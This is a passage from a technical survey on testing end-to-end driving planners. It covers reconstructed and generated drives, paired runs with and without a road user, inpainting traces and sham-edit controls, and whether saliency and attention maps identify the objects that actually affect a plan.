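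The planner avoided a collision in 12 of 54 drives with the incomplete car reconstructed from the recording, and in 34 with RECAST's complete car. With complete cars from two other generators, it avoided a collision in 33 and 30 drives, so having a complete car mattered more than which generator made it. In at least 22 drives, the planner crashed with the incomplete car but not with RECAST's. A tester who used only the incomplete car might have blamed the planner for all 42 crashes.

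Because only the car's appearance differed between these drives, the result also shows that GTRS-Dense relied on that appearance. It doesn't show how the planner would have driven on an empty road. On average, the test car covered only about 17% of its route with either version, so it may have avoided some collisions by driving slowly.

DecoupleGS tests planners in busier scenes. UniAD's success rate fell from 85% on the easy drives to 31% on the extreme ones, and VAD's fell from 82% to 22%. The harder levels have more traffic, worse light and more aggressive drivers all at once, so the drop can't be traced to any one of them.

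### Drives with and without one road user

Staging a dangerous scene shows whether a planner crashes, but not whether its driving depended on the other vehicle. In NeuroNCAP's stationary scenarios, UniAD without correction scored 0.84, of which 0.61 came from the 12.2% of drives without a collision. The remaining 0.23 came from drives with a collision, where its impact speed averaged only about 7% below the reference. UniAD may have braked slightly for the stopped car, or it may have been slowing down anyway. To find out, the tester would have to repeat the drives without the stopped car.

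In an invented example, a tester starts four planners at 10 metres per second and runs each one twice, once with a stopped car 40 metres ahead and once without it.

| Planner | With the stopped car | Without it | NeuroNCAP score | Did the planner use the car? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hits it at 6 m/s | Passes the spot at 10 m/s | 1.6 | yes, but too late |
| B | Hits it at 10 m/s | Passes the spot at 10 m/s | 0 | no sign of it |
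| C | Stops after 20 metres | Stops after 20 metres | 5 | no sign of it |
| D | Stops after 35 metres | Passes the spot at 10 m/s | 5 | yes |

Planners C and D get the same score, but only D is known to have responded to the stopped car. C may have stopped for a red light 20 metres ahead. Turning the light green in both drives would show whether C also responds to the stopped car.

UniSim, NeuroNCAP and DecoupleGS don't report paired closed-loop runs of a rebuilt drive with and without one object. RECAST's paired runs differ in how the car looks, but the car is present in both. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* compares runs with and without one object, but in open loop and on edited photographs. Bansal and colleagues ran closed-loop drives with and without stop signs, but on drawn maps.

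In the closest test on reconstructed drives, Cercola and colleagues found that Alpamayo 1.5 collided far more often when they inserted a stopped car. Even a network that ignored the car would collide more often, because the car is one more thing to hit. Comparing the speeds in each pair of drives, with and without the stopped car, would show whether the network braked for it at all.

Like any closed-loop comparison, a fair comparison of the original and edited scenes needs matched seeds and repeated runs. Many planners also use earlier frames, so NeuroNCAP feeds them images for a short time before each test begins. A deleted car has to be missing from those images too.

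The tester can also render two views at every step, one with the stopped car and one without it. The planner makes a plan from each, but the test car follows only the plan made with the stopped car in view. Each pair of plans then starts from the same position and speed. For planner A, this would show how far the test car was from the stopped car when the two plans began to differ. If the planner keeps a memory of earlier frames, the tester has to maintain a separate memory for each view.

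### Should the other traffic react?

NeuroNCAP's target vehicle follows a fixed course whatever the test car does, as in Euro NCAP, which makes drives easy to compare. There is no other moving traffic, so a queue ahead can't give the test car a second reason to stop, but the results apply to nearly empty roads. In DecoupleGS, the surrounding cars adjust their speed to the vehicle ahead and change lanes when the gain outweighs the braking they impose on others. After an edit, SIMSplat adjusts other road users' paths to avoid new collisions.

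Because of such reactions, deleting one road user can also change what another does. For example, if a pedestrian is deleted, the lead car that had stopped for them may drive on. Three drives can separate the effect of the missing pedestrian from the effect of the lead car moving. The table gives the test car's speed after 3 seconds for two invented planners.

| Scene | Planner E (m/s) | Planner F (m/s) |
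|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian present, lead car stops | 0 | 0 |
| Pedestrian deleted, lead car still stops | 0 | 4 |
| Pedestrian deleted, lead car drives on | 6 | 6 |

Planner F responds to the pedestrian even when the lead car's behaviour stays the same. Deleting the pedestrian changes what planner E does only if the lead car also drives on. A tester who ran only the first and third drives would get the same result for both planners, and might wrongly conclude that E had responded to the pedestrian directly.

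## Can video models generate the drive that did not happen?

A reconstruction can show little beyond what the recording car filmed. A video world model learns from thousands of hours of driving video how streets look and change, and uses this to generate new camera video. It can add a snowstorm or a pedestrian, but it may also change parts of the scene that the tester wanted to keep.

### How the video is made

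The model in *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) is a good example of the design. An encoder compresses video frames into a much smaller set of numbers. A diffusion model starts from random noise and produces a compressed version of the next few frames, which a decoder turns into images. These frames become part of the history used to generate the next ones. NVIDIA built the model by training Cosmos, its general video model, further on about 21,000 hours of driving.

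OmniDreams generates video from four inputs: a first camera image, a text description of the weather and light, a memory of earlier frames, and a drawing of the scene. The drawing shows lane lines and a box for each road user, placed where the camera would see them. In closed loop, the planner proposes a motion, the simulator redraws the lines and boxes from the car's new position, and OmniDreams turns the drawing into video. A tester would remove a cyclist by leaving the cyclist's box out of the drawing.

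### What can current systems change?

The British company Wayve has built a series of these models. GAIA-1 took video, text and driving actions as input, according to the survey *World Models* (2026). GAIA-2 also lets the user set the position, heading and size of other road users, as well as the weather, the time of day and the number of lanes. *GAIA 2 Technical Report* (2025) gives the full list of controls. GAIA-3 can replay a real drive with a different path for the car while keeping everything else consistent, according to *Video Generation Models as World Models* (2026).

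The Waymo World Model builds on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, and generates laser scans as well as camera video. Waymo (2026) says users can control the output through driving actions, scene layout and text, and gives examples that include a tornado and an elephant on the road. Waymo gives no figures for how closely the videos follow the instructions.

In *BirdDreams*, Seo, Seo and colleagues (2026) measured how closely generated video follows a given path. They gave several models the path of a real drive, estimated the car's path from the generated video, and compared it with the path estimated from the real video. Their own model, BirdDreams, was off by an average of 3.8 metres on one dataset and 3.4 metres on nuScenes. A version of OmniDreams that takes a path as input was off by 5.9 and 5.4 metres. A lane is about 3.5 metres wide, so these errors are large, though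 some of the error may come from the estimation and some may lie along the road rather than across it.

A control can also have no effect on the video. *Is Energy Guidance All You Need?* (2026) studies a model that outputs both a plan and a video. Steering changed the plan to hard braking, but the apparent motion in the video stayed the same.

### Why a new video is not yet a counterfactual

Suppose a recording shows a car pulling out of a side street, and someone wants to know what the camera would have filmed if the self-driving car had sped up. A world model generates videos from the first part of the recording and the new action. If a car pulls out in 10% of the drives that begin this way, an accurate model will show one in about 10% of its videos. But the car did pull out in this drive, so every video should include it.

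The computer scientist Judea Pearl's recipe for a counterfactual has three steps:

1. Abduction: infer the hidden circumstances of this particular scene from everything that was recorded, such as the car waiting in the side street.
2. Action: change one thing.
3. Prediction: work out the result under the same circumstances.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, show that world models skip the first step. Let $H$ be the first part of the recording, $L$ the later part, $w$ the hidden circumstances, $a$ the new action and $V$ the resulting video. The model samples from the first distribution below, but the counterfactual is the second:

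$$P_{\text{model}}(V) = \sum_w P(w \mid H)\,P(V \mid w, a)$$

$$P_{\text{counterfactual}}(V) = \sum_w P(w \mid H, L)\,P(V \mid w, a)$$

The two differ only in the evidence about $w$.

Recordings of real traffic can't show what would have happened if the car had acted differently, so Zhang and colleagues used the CARLA simulator. They built 186 cases in which a vehicle pulls out, cuts in or brakes, and ran each case three times: as originally driven, with a new action for the self-driving car, and with the new action but without the event. They then gave two world models the first 1.5 seconds and the new action, and had them generate the next second. A video scores 1 if it matches the second run, which is the true counterfactual, and 0 if it matches the run without the event. Vista scored 0.38 and DrivingWorld 0.31, so their videos were closer to the run without the event.

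The researchers then added the missing evidence. They estimated the depth of each pixel in the rest of the recording, moved the pixels to where they would appear from the new path, and used the world model to fill the gaps. The scores rose to 0.70 and 0.67.

However, pixels from a different drive with a similar event scored almost as well as pixels from the right one (0.62 against 0.66 for Vista), although the images differed far more from the correct video. The score evidently depends on whether a car pulled out, but hardly on whether it was the same car. Both models were also given simulated images unlike their training data, which may have lowered their scores.

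### What can replace the first step?

The simplest substitute for abduction is to reuse the random noise. If the tester generates the original drive as well, its noise is known, and the tester can change one control and run the generator again with the same noise. Different noise can change the outcome by itself. From the same first image, road map and path, BirdDreams generated a collision with one seed and none with another. Reusing the noise doesn't keep everything else fixed, though. Han and colleagues used the same seed for their edited and unedited videos and still found changes outside the edited area.

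The starting noise for a real recording is unknown, so the tester has to estimate noise from which the generator would reproduce the recording, which is called inversion. A rougher method is to add noise to the recorded video and start the generator partway through its steps. Zhang and colleagues did this with Vista to fill gaps. Adding more noise makes it easier to remove an object but erases more of the recording.

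The weakest substitute is to condition the video model on only the first frames. *RISE* (2026) generates 10-second videos of dangerous incidents from a single real image, with text instructions to keep the viewpoint, road, background and initial traffic the same. The image contains no evidence of what happened later in the real drive.

A test of reliance needs only two inputs that differ in one element, not a true counterfactual. The tester can therefore generate both videos, one with the cyclist and one without, from the same noise. Comparing the real recording with a generated video would mix the effect of the cyclist with the planner's response to generated images.

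### What recordings can't settle

Even perfect abduction would not determine how the rest of the traffic should change. In a hypothetical set of recordings, traffic is slow on 80% of streets with a cyclist and 30% of streets without one. Drivers may slow down for cyclists, or cyclists may prefer streets where traffic is already slow. The recordings could look the same in both cases, but removing a cyclist would speed up the traffic only in the first.

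Knowing that cyclists slow traffic doesn't tell us what would have happened on one particular street. Of 100 such streets, 80 would be slow with a cyclist and 30 without. So between 50 and 70 would be slow with a cyclist but fast without one. If a street with a cyclist is slow, the chance that it would have been fast without the cyclist is between 62.5% (50/80) and 87.5% (70/80).

Pan and Bareinboim (2024), in *Counterfactual Image Editing*, prove that images and their labels almost never determine the correct counterfactual image, and that adding a correct diagram of what causes what is still not enough. In their example, most of the older people in the training photographs are men, so an editor may turn a woman into a man when told only to make her older. Their method guarantees consistency only for features the user has chosen to protect.

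A tester can avoid part of the problem by keeping the other road users' boxes where they were in the recording, which isolates the cyclist's effect on the planner.

### The same drive without the cyclist

Suppose a tester requests a recorded drive again without its cyclist. The generator might also change the following things.

| What may change | Possible reason | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The car behind the cyclist speeds up | Slow cars usually have something in front of them | Compare its position in each frame |
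| An oncoming car disappears | Random variation between videos | Run an object detector on both videos |
| The cycle lane disappears | Cyclists and cycle lanes occur together | Compare the lane markings with the map |
| The sky turns grey | More people cycle in good weather | Compare brightness and colour |
| The self-driving car no longer swerves | It had swerved around the cyclist | Estimate its path from both videos |

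*Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues, 2024) uses four measures that testers could adapt. Composition is how well the method reproduces the original when nothing is changed. Effectiveness is whether the requested change happened, minimality is whether other things stayed the same, and realism is whether the result looks like a real image. Before removing a cyclist from a drive, the tester would regenerate the drive with the cyclist still in it. Any differences from the recording would show how much the method alters the scene when no change is requested.

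Realism is a poor substitute for the other three. In *Drive&Gen*, a Waymo study, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) withheld all the object boxes from their generator, which then put the cars in very different places. But the Fréchet video distance, a realism score for which lower is better, barely changed, from 39.9 to 39.0.

### Running a planner on real and generated video

Wang and colleagues also gave the same planner real and generated videos of 5,000 scenes. The generator received each scene's road map, object boxes, weather, time of day and the recording car's path. Along with the video, the planner, which is built on a vision-language model, received the car's past motion and a route instruction.

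For each scene, they drew 10 trajectories from the planner for the real video and 10 for the generated one, and measured the distance between the two sets. They then shuffled the 20 trajectories into two random groups 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles gave a larger distance than the original sets, they counted the planner's response as different. If the two videos were identical, about 95% of scenes should show no difference.

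| Video | Scenes with no detectable difference from real video (%) | Average error over 5 seconds (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Real | (95 expected) | 0.75 |
| Generated, same conditions | 69.6 | 0.86 |
| Generated, rain | 69.3 | 0.87 |
| Generated, night | 67.7 | 0.88 |
| Generated, no object boxes given | 55.3 | 1.12 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the planner responds broadly similarly to real and generated video. But generation alone detectably changed the plans in 30% of scenes, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Withholding every box added only 14 percentage points. A tester who compared a real video with a generated one could easily mistake the effect of generation for the effect of a missing road user.

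The plans showed no detectable difference in 55% of scenes when the generator could put the traffic anywhere, which is also surprising. Many of these scenes may have had no traffic that mattered, or the planner may have relied mostly on the car's past motion. Ten trajectories per video may also be too few to detect small changes.

Withholding the boxes does not remove the traffic. During training, the researchers randomly withheld each type of input 10% of the time, so the generator learned to invent traffic when it received no boxes. To test the effect of one cyclist, a tester would have to delete only that cyclist's box and keep the others. Wang and colleagues did not do this.

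Other groups have connected planners to generated video in a closed loop. *HelloWorld* (2026) shows example drives in which Alpamayo 1.5 plans each step from generated images. The generator continues from its own earlier output, so both move steadily further from the recorded drive. In *BoschDreams-7V* (2026), an AI agent edits a 3D layout of a recorded drive, for instance by adding a hidden pedestrian who steps out. The generator then renders seven camera views for a pass-or-fail test. The planner can change its controls only every 0.8 seconds. At 10 metres per second, the car travels 8 metres in that time, so some collisions could be due to the simulator's delay.

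### Wider range, weaker control

Generated video suits scenes that a recording can't supply, including routes far from the recorded one, where Waymo notes that reconstructions break down. Some generators can also produce the reactions of other drivers. Seo and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of videos, one from BirdDreams and one from a version of OmniDreams, in which the self-driving car left its recorded path. Participants found the other vehicles' behaviour more realistic in BirdDreams' video in 57% of comparisons and in OmniDreams' video in 24%. They still flagged a missing reaction in BirdDreams' video in 11% of all comparisons.

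An edited reconstruction is usually a better choice than a video model for removing or moving one road user near the recorded path, because the software sets each object's position directly and leaves the rest of the reconstruction unchanged. Zhang and colleagues' method combines the two approaches by keeping what the recording shows and generating only what is missing.

### When the generator and the planner share a bias

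Generators learn from recorded drives, as many planners do, so both may learn the same coincidences. Suppose a planner ignores red lights and stops only because the car ahead has stopped. A tester checks for this by asking the generator for a red light on an empty road. If red lights nearly always came with a queue in the generator's training data, the generator may add a stopped car. The planner then stops for the car, and the tester wrongly concludes that it obeys the light.

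The same thing could happen with the car's own actions. Zhang and colleagues note that giving a model an action is equivalent to setting that action from outside only if the recorded action reveals nothing more about the scene than the history does. Recorded braking can reveal more, because drivers usually brake for a reason. If a planner brakes needlessly in closed loop, the generator may add a reason to brake, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, and the planner's mistake would look like foresight. Fixing the other road users' boxes reduces this risk, but it also prevents those road users from reacting.

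Automatic checks may not catch these additions. Melistas and colleagues measure effectiveness with predictors trained on the same kind of data as the generator, so they can learn the same coincidences. Having people look through a sample of the videos for objects nobody requested is safer. Testers can also repeat the most important cases in a simulator such as CARLA, where a stopped car appears only if a program puts it there.

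## Is the network reacting to the missing object or to the edit?

Erasing a pedestrian from a photograph leaves traces of the edit, such as a smooth patch where the software filled in the road, or the pedestrian's shadow. If the driving plan changes, the network may be responding to the missing pedestrian or to these traces. Comparing the original photograph with the edited one, as a removal test does, doesn't separate the two causes because the photographs differ in both respects.

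| | No editing traces | Editing traces |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian present | Original photograph | Sham edit |
| Pedestrian absent | Photograph of the same street without the pedestrian | Edited photograph |

A sham edit leaves similar traces but removes nothing relevant to driving, so any response to it comes from the traces.

### When a hole acts as evidence

Researchers first met this problem with image classifiers, when they hid parts of an image to see which parts mattered. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of each image with a constant colour. A standard classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new classifiers trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered images still contained most of the useful information, and the first classifier had failed mainly because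 they were unlike its training images.

Their benchmark, ROAR (remove and retrain), therefore trains new classifiers on the altered images before measuring accuracy. They tested this on artificial data in which only 4 of 16 features carried information. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even when they removed the 12 useless features first, but with retraining it stayed the same until they started removing the four informative ones.

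Retraining is less useful for testing a planner, because the retrained planner is a different network. If its training data had no pedestrians, it might learn to stop for the lead car instead. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also found that ROAR is biased towards blurry maps of pixel importance.

Blacking out part of an image can also cause a network to give a wrong answer, an effect that Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) call missingness bias. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, they blacked out small squares in a photograph of a flatworm, and a classifier labelled it a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were missing. Filling the squares in other ways led to similar conclusions. A planner might mistake a black rectangle on the road for an obstacle and keep braking after the pedestrian has been edited out. Li and colleagues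 used partial convolution to avoid such effects in their model of human drivers.

Jain and colleagues largely avoided the bias by using a vision transformer, a network that turns each small square of an image into a token. They dropped the tokens for the unwanted squares, so they didn't have to fill those squares with anything. A vision transformer can still show the bias if the tester blacks out the squares instead. When Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) blacked out squares of brain scans in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, a vision transformer changed its answer from "tumour" to "healthy" although the tumour was still visible.

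A simple linear correction to the classifier's outputs, fitted so that predictions for damaged images match those for the originals, reduced the bias. For a planner, the correction would have to be fitted on sham edits, because fitting it on scenes with erased pedestrians would cancel the response that the test is meant to measure.

### Traces in an edited street scene

Editing an object out of a scene can leave remnants that the network may keep responding to. The edit can also introduce new flaws, which may cause a response of their own.

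| Trace | Example | Likely error in the measured reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow or reflection | An erased pedestrian's shadow still crosses the lane | Too small |
| Tail-light glare | A red glow remains on the road behind an erased car | Too small |
| Disagreement between sensors | The pedestrian is still visible to a second camera or as a gap in the laser scan | Too small |
| Blurred texture | A smooth patch covers part of the lane | Either way |
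| Flicker | The painted patch changes from frame to frame and seems to move | Either way |
| Rendering error | A smear remains where a reconstructed car stood | Either way |

A smooth patch left where a pedestrian was removed can make the pedestrian's effect on the planner look too large or too small. If the planner swerves around the patch, the pedestrian seems to have mattered more than they did. If it stops for the patch as it had for the pedestrian, the pedestrian seems not to have mattered at all.

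Edits can also alter parts of the image far from the object. Many inpainting tools compress the whole image, generate the missing part in compressed form and then decode everything. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu, 2026) shows that this process slightly changes even the regions the tool was supposed to leave alone, mainly by removing fine detail such as camera noise. The paper's 30,000 test photographs include about 12,000 street scenes.

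Two commercial detectors of AI-made images were more than 90% accurate at telling ordinary inpainted images from real ones. Copying the original pixels back everywhere outside the mask cut their accuracy to about 55%, close to guessing. The inpainted regions were unchanged, so the detectors had relied mostly on changes to the rest of the image. Another detector flagged 91% of real photographs as fake after they had only been compressed and decoded.

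Testers of driving networks can also copy the original pixels back outside the mask. But this restores any shadow or glare the tool removed there, so the mask has to cover those as well.

### What people notice

Many researchers ask people to check their edits. For the tool comparison in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, five annotators answered four questions about each edit on a five-point scale. They judged realism from the edited image alone, then saw the original beside it for the other three questions.

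| Question | ObjectClear | RORem | DiffuEraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the edited image look real? | 4.45 | 3.40 | 3.19 |
| Has the object gone, with a good background in its place? | 4.64 | 3.65 | 3.24 |
| Have its shadows, reflections and glare gone? | 4.67 | 3.44 | 3.21 |
| Is the rest of the image intact? | 4.70 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Average | 4.61 | 3.65 | 3.40 |

ObjectClear's lead was largest on shadows, reflections and glare. This is a good reason to choose it, but the ratings don't measure what a driving network would detect. In Nebioglu and colleagues' study, 153 people recognised 63.8% of the inpainted images as edited, while the two commercial detectors caught 83% and 86%. Evidently, an image that looks untouched to a person can contain traces that a network can detect.

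Unlike those detectors, a planner was not trained to look for edits. It may ignore a trace that a detector finds easily, or respond to one that both people and detectors miss. To find out, the tester has to run the planner on images that contain the traces.

### Controls for a removal test

Yang and colleagues first checked their edits with an independent object detector, Faster R-CNN. It found the pedestrian in all the original images and in 8.5% of the images after removal. Removing the pedestrian moved the networks' plans 0.23 to 0.47 times as far as darkening the image did across all edits, and 0.30 to 0.64 times as far across edits that passed the detector check. Failed removals probably made the networks' reliance on pedestrians look smaller than it was. A detector check can't rule out a leftover shadow, and it doesn't measure the effect of the patch painted in the pedestrian's place.

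To measure the effect of the edit itself, they pasted inpainted patches onto empty road. The plans moved 5% to 17% as far as they did when a pedestrian disappeared. If a removal moves a plan by 0.20 metres, roughly 1 to 3 centimetres would be due to the painting. But empty road is easier to paint than the kerbs, parked cars or crossings behind many pedestrians. Erasing an irrelevant object of the same size, at a similar distance and against a similar background, would be a closer comparison.

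Another control is to repeat the test with a second editing tool. In *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026) asked people and 19 vision-language models to describe everyday scenes with and without certain objects. Compared with people's descriptions, the models' depended too much on large objects. The result held when the researchers remade all 1,306 edits with an older tool that works differently and sometimes leaves visible flaws, so one tool's flaws are unlikely to explain it. But they used the same masks with both tools, so both could have left the same shadows.

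A tester can also erase the pedestrian and then copy the pedestrian's original pixels back in. The resulting image contains the pedestrian along with every change the tool made elsewhere. If the network's plan returns to the original one, those changes didn't affect it. Nebioglu and colleagues made images this way, and one detector flagged 88% of them as fake, compared with 1% of untouched photographs. This control can't test the patch painted where the pedestrian stood, because the pedestrian covers it again.

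A tester can avoid editing by photographing the same street with and without a pedestrian, as Yang and colleagues plan to do with their own vehicle. Clouds, other traffic and the camera's position may still change between the two photographs, so the tester needs repeated photographs of the unchanged street to measure how much these differences alone affect the network's plan. Staging enough scenes would be slow, and some, such as a child running into the road, would be too dangerous. A small set of these pairs would be most useful for checking edits. The tester could erase the pedestrian from one photograph in each pair and see whether the network's plan matches its plan for the real empty street.

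### Subtracting the response to a sham edit

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling* uses subtraction when it edits the text that a driving model writes. It subtracts the response to a paraphrase with the same meaning from the response to a changed meaning. For its image edits, it relies on manual checks instead, but the same idea applies. Let $x$ be the original image, $x_r$ the image with the object removed and $x_s$ the sham edit. If the effects of the object and the traces simply add up, the effect of removing the object is

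$$\bigl[f(x_r)-f(x)\bigr]-\bigl[f(x_s)-f(x)\bigr] = f(x_r)-f(x_s)$$

The original plan cancels out, so the tester can directly compare the plans for the two edited images. Subtracting one displacement from the other is not equivalent, because displacement here is a distance without a direction. The table shows the final planned positions in three invented cases.

| Shift after removal | Shift after sham edit | Difference between displacements (m) | Distance between the two plans (m) |
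|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m forwards | 0.3 m forwards | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1.0 m forwards | 0.3 m backwards | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 0.3 m forwards and 0.4 m left | 0.4 m left | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In the last case, removing the object moves the plan by 0.5 metres in total. Subtracting the sham displacement of 0.4 metres leaves 0.1 metres, although the object's absence moves the plan by 0.3 metres.

Even comparing plans fails if the effects of the object and the edit aren't additive. Suppose a planner stops for pedestrians and also for any strange patch in its lane. After the sham edit, the pedestrian is still there, so the planner stops as it did in the original scene. After the pedestrian is removed, it stops for the painted patch. The plan is the same in all three scenes, and the tester wrongly concludes that the planner ignores pedestrians. Adding a painted patch to a similar street without a pedestrian would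 expose the mistake, because the planner would stop there too.

Subtracting the sham edit's effect also can't correct for a shadow left behind by the removal if the sham edit leaves none. If the planner samples its trajectories at random, the tester has to average over many samples. Instead of subtracting, the tester can make 20 sham edits per scene and count a removal only if it moves the plan further than at least 19 of them.

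### Does realistic inpainting solve the problem?

*What Do They See?* argues that photorealistic inpainting keeps the edited images close to what the network normally sees, so testers can attribute a changed plan to the missing object. Painted road is less strange than a black rectangle and probably causes a smaller response, but the study reports no sham edits for Alpamayo 1 to measure that response. Yang and colleagues' figures of 5% to 17% suggest that the traces of inpainting may have little effect on average, but they tested different networks with a different inpainting tool.

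The study also compared the network's internal features for the original and painted regions, using 1 minus their cosine similarity. It reports values around −0.0000001 and interprets them as a sign that the painted region is more self-consistent than the original. This measure can't be negative and is 0 when two vectors point in the same direction, so the values are probably rounding errors. They don't show whether the edits left traces.

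Small traces of the edit could still affect the plan. In one scene, a removal hardly changed the signal that Alpamayo 1's language model passes to the trajectory generator, yet the plan moved by an average of 1.18 metres. *What Do They See?* describes the generator as a nonlinear amplifier of small differences, though random variation between runs may also have contributed to the shift. If the generator does amplify small differences, a faint trace could have a large effect in some scenes even if the average effect is small.

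A realistic background may also differ from what was really behind the object. To erase a bus, the tool has to invent a large piece of street, and it might paint a convincing parked car or a clear lane where there was really a queue. The network could reasonably respond to that invented street, so its response would not be due to the missing bus alone. Buses had the largest average effect in the study, so sham edits of the same size are especially important for checking that result.

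### Real and rendered images

In a reconstructed drive, the tester can render the scene both with and without the pedestrian. Rendering errors common to both versions then cancel out when the network's responses are compared, unless those errors change how strongly it responds to pedestrians. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) defines the reality gap as the difference between a simulated observation or behaviour and its real counterpart. Separately, random differences between repeated simulator runs make this gap harder to measure.

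In *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, Lindström, Hess and Lilja (2024) carried out the first large study of this gap with neural rendering. They ran object detectors and a road-mapping network on real images and on images rendered from radiance fields. Further training made the networks more robust to rendering errors and sometimes improved their results on real images. Like ROAR, this training has the drawback for testers that it changes the network under test.

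Planners can also respond differently to real and synthetic images, as one did on the generated video in *Drive&Gen*. On the recorded path, a tester can measure this gap as the distance between the plan for a real image and the plan for a rendered copy of the same view.

*Cam2Sim* (2026) compares how a DAVE-2 steering network drives on a real street with three bends and parked cars, in a plain CARLA copy of that street, and in the same copy with camera images rendered by Gaussian splatting. Only the images differ between the two simulated drives, so comparing them shows how much the look of the images matters. Differences between the simulated and real drives may also come from how the simulator models the car.

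*NVIDIA OmniDreams* reports that four driving models ranked in the same order in reconstructed and generated simulations. Three of the four were Alpamayo 1.5 with four, two and one cameras, which one would expect to rank in that order anyway. Two simulators can also produce the same ranking but differ in how much a pedestrian changes a model's plan.

The gap also tends to grow as the car leaves the recorded path. *AETHER* (2026) sets a limit for each planner, the fidelity radius:

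$$\delta^\star = \sup\{\delta : \rho(\delta') \ge \tau \ \text{for all}\ \delta' \le \delta\}$$

Here $\rho(\delta)$ measures how well the planner performs on images rendered at a distance $\delta$ from the recorded path, relative to images rendered on the path, and $\tau$ is the lowest acceptable value. Software that repairs the rendered images increases the radius but doesn't remove the limit.

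Discarding every drive that goes beyond the radius can bias the result. If the radius is 2 metres and the planner sometimes swerves 3 metres to avoid a pedestrian, the discarded drives would be the ones in which it responded most strongly. A better method would be to keep every pair of drives, with and without the pedestrian, and compare the two until either car leaves the radius.

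## Do attention and saliency maps pick out the objects that matter?

Most attention and saliency maps come from the unedited scene, so the network has no painted patch or leftover shadow to react to. They also take less computation, because one run of a planner can give an attention weight for every object, while a removal test needs a separate run for each. But a map can replace a removal test only if the objects it highlights are the ones whose removal changes the plan.

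### What the maps compute

The simplest saliency maps use gradients. If $v$ is the planned speed and $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$, the pixel's score is $\lvert\partial v/\partial x_i\rvert$, the rate at which the planned speed changes with the pixel's brightness. This rate can be zero even for an object that matters a lot. Suppose a planner computes a score $p$, between 0 and 1, for the evidence that a pedestrian is present. The planned speed falls steadily from 10 metres per second at $p=0$ to zero at $p=0.5$, and stays at zero for higher scores. A clearly visible pedestrian gives $p=1$. Changing $p$ slightly then leaves the planned speed at zero, so the gradient is zero, but removing the pedestrian would raise the planned speed to 10 metres per second.

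Integrated Gradients avoids this problem by averaging the gradients along a path from a baseline image $b$, often a black one, to the real image $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i-b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(b+\alpha(x-b))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the two images. They depend on which image is chosen as the baseline. A black image, like a scene with an object blacked out, is unlike the images a driving network is trained on.

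Grad-CAM uses the feature maps of a late convolutional layer instead of the pixels. If $A^k$ is the $k$-th feature map and $w_k$ the average gradient of the output with respect to it, the saliency map is

$$\max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k w_k A^k\Bigr)$$

A Grad-CAM map is coarse because late layers have few cells. It also drops every region that lowers the output, so a map of the planned speed would leave out a pedestrian who makes the car brake, unless the tester maps the negative of the speed.

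Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how much the output changes. This is already an intervention, but a crude one, because a patch seldom matches a single object and has the same drawbacks as any blacked-out region. A variant called RISE covers many random parts of the image at once and averages the results.

Planners built on transformers also produce attention weights. Each layer has several attention heads, which run side by side. In head $h$ of layer $l$, the weight $A^{(l,h)}_{y,o}$ is the share of information that output token $y$ takes from object token $o$. There are three common ways to combine these weights into one score per object:

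| Method | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Last | Average the weights over the heads of the last layer |
| Sum | Add the weights over all heads and layers |
| Rollout | Average the heads in each layer, add the identity matrix, and multiply the layers' matrices together |

The identity matrix in rollout stands for the part of each token that passes through a layer unchanged.

An object with a large attention weight can have a small effect, because the weight multiplies a vector that may contribute little to the output. If the lead car has a weight of 0.6 and its vector contributes 0.1 to braking before weighting, the car adds 0.06. A pedestrian with a weight of 0.2 and a contribution of 3 adds 0.6, ten times as much.

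### Two early tests on steering networks

Researchers began checking such maps with interventions in 2017. In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) studied PilotNet, an NVIDIA network that steers from a single front-camera image. To make a map, they averaged the feature maps in each convolutional layer. Starting at the top layer, they enlarged the average to the size of the one below, multiplied the two, and repeated this with the result down to the image. The maps highlighted lane markings, the edges of parked cars and the grass beside the road.

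They then shifted the highlighted pixels and a 30-pixel margin around them sideways, leaving the rest of the image in place. Across 200 images, the median change in steering was nearly as large as when they shifted the whole image. Shifting only the background had a much smaller effect.

The check was necessary because the map doesn't reflect PilotNet's last three layers, which turn the features into a steering command. It could highlight features that those layers don't use. The test is evidence that the highlighted area as a whole affects steering, but not that each object in it does. If a lane marking and a parked car are both highlighted, the marking alone might have caused the change in steering. Shifting a randomly chosen area of the same size would have shown how much of the effect came from the area's size.

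In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, Kim and Canny (2017) used a steering network with a built-in attention layer that weighted 200 cells of the image. They grouped the heavily weighted areas into blobs, set the pixels in one blob at a time to zero, and discarded the blobs that did not affect the steering prediction. They discarded 62% of the blobs on one dataset and 58% on another.

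Kim and Canny suggest that the attention layer has to pick out everything that might matter, and that later layers determine what affects the steering. For example, the attention layer may highlight bushes where road signs often stand, and the later layers then detect no sign there. The network has used information from the bushes, but the steering stays the same.

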